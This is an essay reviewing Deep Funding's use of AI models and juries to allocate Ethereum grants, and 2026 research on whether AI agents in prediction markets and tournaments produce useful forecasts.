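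ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports a different objection from Sreeram Kannan, founder of the Ethereum project EigenLayer. He considers jailbreaks a short-term problem. He is more concerned that the question of what is best to fund never gets a correct answer, so a market has nothing to settle on. Distilled judgement avoids this problem by settling the market on the jury's opinion, but then the result can't be much better than the jury.

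### Deep Funding

Deep Funding applies distilled judgement to grants for the open-source software that Ethereum depends on. In *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, an organiser at the Ethereum Foundation explains the method using the example of a teacher who has time to grade only 100 of 1,000 assignments. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the model that best matches the teacher's 100 grades determines the rest. In Deep Funding, jurors say which of two software projects matters more and by how much, and models propose a share of the money for every project. Buterin committed over $170,000 to a first pilot covering about 4,300 projects.

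A trial in late 2025 was much smaller. Jurors made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects, and 30 contestants submitted predictions, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The winning model's predictions determined how the money was split. Separately, traders staked over $10,000 in a market on the jury's verdicts. Ten model builders received money to trade with, of whom five made a profit and three made a small loss.

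The market used about $44,000 of liquidity and returned about $38,000. The organisers regard the $6,000 difference as the price of the information, assuming the market ended closer to the jury's scores than it began. The traders' profits are weak evidence that it did, since a subsidy of this size lets many of them profit. The trial also provides little evidence about rare checks, because 700 comparisons, with only 990 possible pairs among 45 projects, is far more than 0.01%.

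Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source software, then approved $350,000 for a larger round with 98 projects. The trial's winning model helped choose them. It picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organisers then removed some by hand. Markets set each project's share of the money and its "originality", the percentage of that share it keeps instead of passing on to the software it uses. If the program go-ethereum had a 10% share and an originality score of 80%, it would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000.

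A project can profit from buying its own tokens to raise its score, because a higher score brings a larger grant. The organisers argue that such a project only hands profits to other traders, but that is true only of the bet and leaves out the grant. In the example, pushing go-ethereum's originality to 100% would be worth $7,000. If the jury later sets it at 80%, the project loses at most 20 cents on each token, so the manipulation pays unless it has to buy more than 35,000 tokens. Model builders had placed only $1,500 of trades in the round when the organisers published these figures. Yeung and Mehta's design has a better safeguard because jurors can examine suspicious cases and overrule the market.

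### The jury

Human judgement was the hardest part to supply. Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' voting app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the first phase disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. The median juror's answer rated one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a ratio of 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing code in it, and Solidity received roughly a quarter of the funding.

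The new app opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. About 20 people completed the whole process. The best answers came from sessions in which an organiser met or called a project's developers. Niemerg now recommends requiring projects to take part in the judging to receive money.

AI worked well as an assistant but less well as a substitute for human judges. It drafted lists of the software each project relies on and nearly always identified the three to five most important items. Developers then corrected perhaps four to seven entries instead of starting from a list of 70. But when Niemerg had a language model imitate the ten most active jurors, the model tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer with round multiples such as five.

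To correct this, Niemerg based the app's recommendations on weights by David Gasquez, a data scientist who had won an earlier Gitcoin forecasting contest, and told the model to disagree with them less than 10% of the time. Jurors see the recommendation beside each comparison, so a model that predicts their answers well may be predicting the advice they received. Showing the recommendation only after jurors have answered would mostly fix this.

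A three-person committee decides which of the jurors' answers count. One member, Devansh Mehta, also helps run the round, and the organisers added Deep Funding's own code to the list of recipients so that the project could support itself. This gives a few people a lot of power in a system whose human part is supposed to have a whole community's trust.

A model contest in June 2026 showed that an entrant can get a near-perfect score by copying the jury's checks once they are public. On June 3 the organisers released jury-based weights for 50 of the 98 projects. An entrant called Achankun had spent three months reducing the error score from 0.43 to 0.26, according to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. Achankun then copied the 50 weights, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, and reached the top of the public leaderboard with an error of practically zero. If used to distribute funds,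 this submission would have left nearly half the projects with almost no money. The organisers kept other jury data back for the final ranking, which copying the released weights would not predict.

Forecasts are easier to reward when they predict a decision that people will make anyway. In 2025, 11 models predicted how an earlier Gitcoin round would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing, according to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. The Ethereum Foundation organiser proposed a similar test for social media, in which models would predict which posts on X will get a Community Note, a correction that users write and vote on. Notes take about five hours to appear, and early warnings might cut that to 30 minutes. People would settle every prediction within two days, so forecasters would not depend on rare checks.

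## Do markets of AI agents produce useful forecasts?

The transactions on Omen show that software agents can trade, but the resulting prices are useful only if they provide information that readers could not get more easily elsewhere. A price might combine information from agents that know different things. Many agents might be more accurate than one, even if they all read the same news. Agents might also correct prices that human traders have already set. Researchers tested all three possibilities in 2026, mostly in separate experiments.

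### Combining private facts

For *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) set up markets with three AI traders who each had private information. A typical question was whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million, and the answer depended on whether its sales had beaten a target in countries A, B and C. Success and failure were equally likely in each country. The traders knew the rule connecting sales to profits, and their combined information was enough to determine the answer. They took turns trading with an automated market maker.

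In the easiest version, the company reaches its profit target if at least two countries do well, and all three have. The first trader knows only that A did well. There is a 3/4 chance that at least one of the other two did well, so the trader should move the price to 75 cents. The second trader, who knows that B did well, should realise that the first had good news and push the price to a dollar. The two middle versions require success in all three countries. In the easier one, C did badly, which the third trader knows without any inference. In the harder one, all three did well, and the third trader has to infer the other two facts from the price.

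In the hardest version, each trader knows the results for two of the three countries, and the company reaches its target only if exactly two countries do well. All three have done well, so the right answer is No. The first trader doesn't know about A and the second doesn't know about B, so both set the price at 50 cents. The third trader knows that A and B did well and has to infer C's result from the earlier prices. If C had done badly, the second trader would have seen that, and would have known from the first trader's price that B and C had not both done badly. The second trader would then have concluded that B did well, making exactly two, and pushed the price to a dollar. Since the price stayed at 50 cents, C must have done well, and the third trader should push the price to zero.

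Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets, using eight small or older models. The median market gave the right answer a probability close to 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. The average was much worse than the median because some markets ended up giving the wrong answer a probability close to 1. More capable models produced fewer of these failures but barely improved the typical market. Letting the traders post messages, giving them more rounds or telling them to plan ahead made no detectable difference.

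In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the best models available. These markets did better than the earlier ones in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they failed about as often as before, but their prices tended to end near 50 cents instead of strongly favoring the wrong outcome. This is still an improvement, because a reader is less likely to act on a price of 50 cents.

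People also find this kind of reasoning hard, and in experiments most manage no more than two steps. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 laboratory markets with human traders, where prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

The easier versions resemble a market that a company might want, in which a different agent reads each regional office's sales records. Omen's traders, by contrast, mostly work from public news, so they have few private facts to combine.

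### Many copies of one model

A crowd with the same information can still beat an individual if its members make different mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The copies traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer to each. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that both always fail on the same questions.

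Suppose *N* forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Their average has a variance of σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The average of *n* independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten copies, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, also about 1.4, so a thousand copies would be hardly more useful than ten.

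A market price is not a simple average, so the formula is only a guide, but the accuracy figures are consistent with it. The market got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, a difference within the margin of error. (The paper also gives 67.6% for a market with one hostile trader, and its appendix gives 68.0% for ten honest ones, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.) Markets with forty copies did no better than one copy alone.

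Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%. The accuracy lost by avoiding such models could therefore outweigh the benefit of more variety. Mixing model families is more promising, because copies from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

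The experiment used small models on trivia-like questions whose answers were already known. The agents did no research and had no private information, so no trader could improve the market's forecast by finding a document that the others had missed. The experiment did not include Olas traders, who do use news. Judging from how the system works, those who buy estimates from the same mechs probably share many errors. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.70, the 361 daily agents that Gnosis counted in July 2025 would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

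Results from stronger systems suggest that a few good forecasters are better than a crowd. In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus took the median of AI bots' forecasts, without using a market, and compared it with the forecasts of a team of ten professionals. The best bot scored 4.5 points per question below the professionals. Teams of two to ten leading bots scored about 2 points below, though the difference could be chance, and larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, the top ten bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

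Markets limit the influence of weak forecasters, because those who keep losing money have less to bet with. The OLAS activity rewards weaken this effect.

### Trading against people

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. The models could search the web and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. After 57 days, in March 2026, each had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. The models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks, where the average return was −1.1%, or −1.4% excluding one model that never placed a trade there.

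Newer models have since replaced all six. Their losses are also a poor measure of how well they forecast, partly because trading is expensive. On these platforms, the buying price is often two to five cents above the selling price. Someone who buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4%. An agent that agreed with the market about everything, but bought and sold with its whole account six times at that cost, would lose about 22%.

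Profit can be just as misleading about a forecaster's accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents when the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the market, but makes 10 cents per Yes share on average.

They also derive betting rules that connect profit to accuracy. For a yes-or-no contract, one such rule is to buy 2(*p* − *q*) shares, where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the price, and to bet on No if the result is negative. If the true chance is *r*, and the bet is too small to move the price, the expected profit before fees is:

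2(*p* − *q*)(*r* − *q*) = [(*q* − *r*)² − (*p* − *r*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy over the market. The last term, the disagreement part, depends only on how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. In the example, the accuracy part is −0.08 and the disagreement part is +0.16, for a profit of 8 cents. Under this rule, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market will make money on average if fees and the gap between buying and selling prices are small enough.

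The choice of betting rule can determine whether the same forecasts make or lose money. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed up to 58 bets by a Polymarket agent under five rules, without changing its forecasts. Betting $10 each time lost 10.7%. Betting more when the agent saw a larger advantage lost 55.5%. The paper's own rule, which rejected some bets and limited the size of others, made 15.9%. The sample is small, but this rule made money even though the forecasts were poor. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.329. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

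Scoring the forecasts directly would avoid these problems, but it takes many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that an 80% chance of detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over the market requires about 350 resolved predictions. The six models on Kalshi had 700 settled positions between them, or about 117 each. Their losses do show that any advantage they had was too small to cover their costs and betting mistakes.

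### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

AI forecasters improved quickly over the following months. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in Metaculus's summer tournament a year later, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

ForecastBench, another large comparison, produced a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair.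 The institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because the professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data, compared 527 entries with the prices of the markets they were forecasting. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest system, from the company Cassi, had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, a difference that would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

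The comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while they saw a price from ten days earlier. But many entrants would have scored higher by copying even the older price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored about 51.5 without seeing a price, on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50. They scored 68.1 when given the price, and submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

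AI forecasts seem most useful when market prices are near 50%. In *TimeSeek* (2026), seven of ten models beat the market on such questions, and the models did worst against prices near 0 or 100%. Dominus found the same pattern. This is mildly encouraging for Buterin's small markets, where there may be no informed human price to beat. Beating Omen's opening prices is a different test, however, because a price of 50 cents on Polymarket may mean that people have looked at the evidence and disagree.

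### Asking directly

As AI forecasters improve, the case for asking several of them directly and averaging their answers gets stronger. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A competing system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. These forecasts could all be wrong despite agreeing, but a sponsor can get them without waiting for anyone to trade.

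In the constant-product market described earlier, a trader who spends the $8 to learn the true chance needs $40 of liquidity to earn it back if that chance is 80%, or nearly $400 if it is 60%. The sponsor then expects to lose $8, the same amount it would have cost to buy the forecast. A market can be cheaper only if the traders already have the information or can use the same research in many markets.

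Private information, which Hall also emphasised, is therefore the best reason to use a market. An agent with access to a regional office's sales records can trade on them at almost no extra cost. Galanis's easier markets suggest that AI traders can combine such facts when the reasoning is simple. The company could instead collect the agents' records and give them to one model. This would probably work better if the agents cooperate, but when they belong to people with different interests, a market gives them a reason to reveal what they know.

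Open entry is a weaker reason to use a market, because a forecasting tournament also lets anyone with a better method profit from it without first persuading the sponsor. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes for its spring tournament, which attracted 111 outside bots using different models and research methods. The prizes came to about $168 for each of the 297 scored questions, far more than the sponsor of a $10 market can lose. But a tournament sponsor can also use the results to decide whom to buy later forecasts from. The median forecast of ten leading bots nearly tied with the professionals in the summer, without any trading.

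A market may deal with dishonest participants better than a debate does. Begin and colleagues compared their market with a debate in which the copies of the model argued before answering. With one hostile copy out of ten, debate got 74.0% right and the market 67.6%. With nine hostile copies, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. The market's 59.6% is still not much better than guessing between two answers, and a sponsor who chooses the forecasters should rarely have nine hostile ones out of ten.

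*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also provides some evidence against simple averaging. The plain average of several language models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of a human prediction market, even when the forecasts came from matching dates. The researchers suggest that the market did better because its traders chose questions they knew about and reacted to each other. If so, AI agents might also benefit from trading. But the forecasters and the method of combining forecasts both differed, so the comparison can't separate the benefits of a market from those of knowledgeable humans. A better test would give the same strong agents the same questions and research budget, and compare their average forecast with the price they reach by trading.

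### Use in decisions

People do want AI forecasts. FutureSearch charges for them, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts supplied directly by three companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, next to those of experts and Metaculus users. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If true, this shows that a good forecast can be very valuable to a trader, but it is little evidence of its value to anyone making a decision.

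There is less evidence for market forecasts. Galanis notes that large companies and governments have run prediction markets for their own use, and cites research in which Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation and economic growth were at least as accurate as those of professionals. Neither fact shows how often a price changed what somebody did. Asterisk's account of Metaculus, mentioned earlier, is discouraging because the people who could have used Metaculus's conditional forecasts ignored them.

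Deep Funding is the clearest case of a market forecast with consequences, because its organisers had decided in advance to act on the prices. Traders therefore knew that the answers mattered. Most of Omen's questions were not tied to a decision. Olas could test demand by letting outsiders pay to open their own questions and reporting how many return with a second one.
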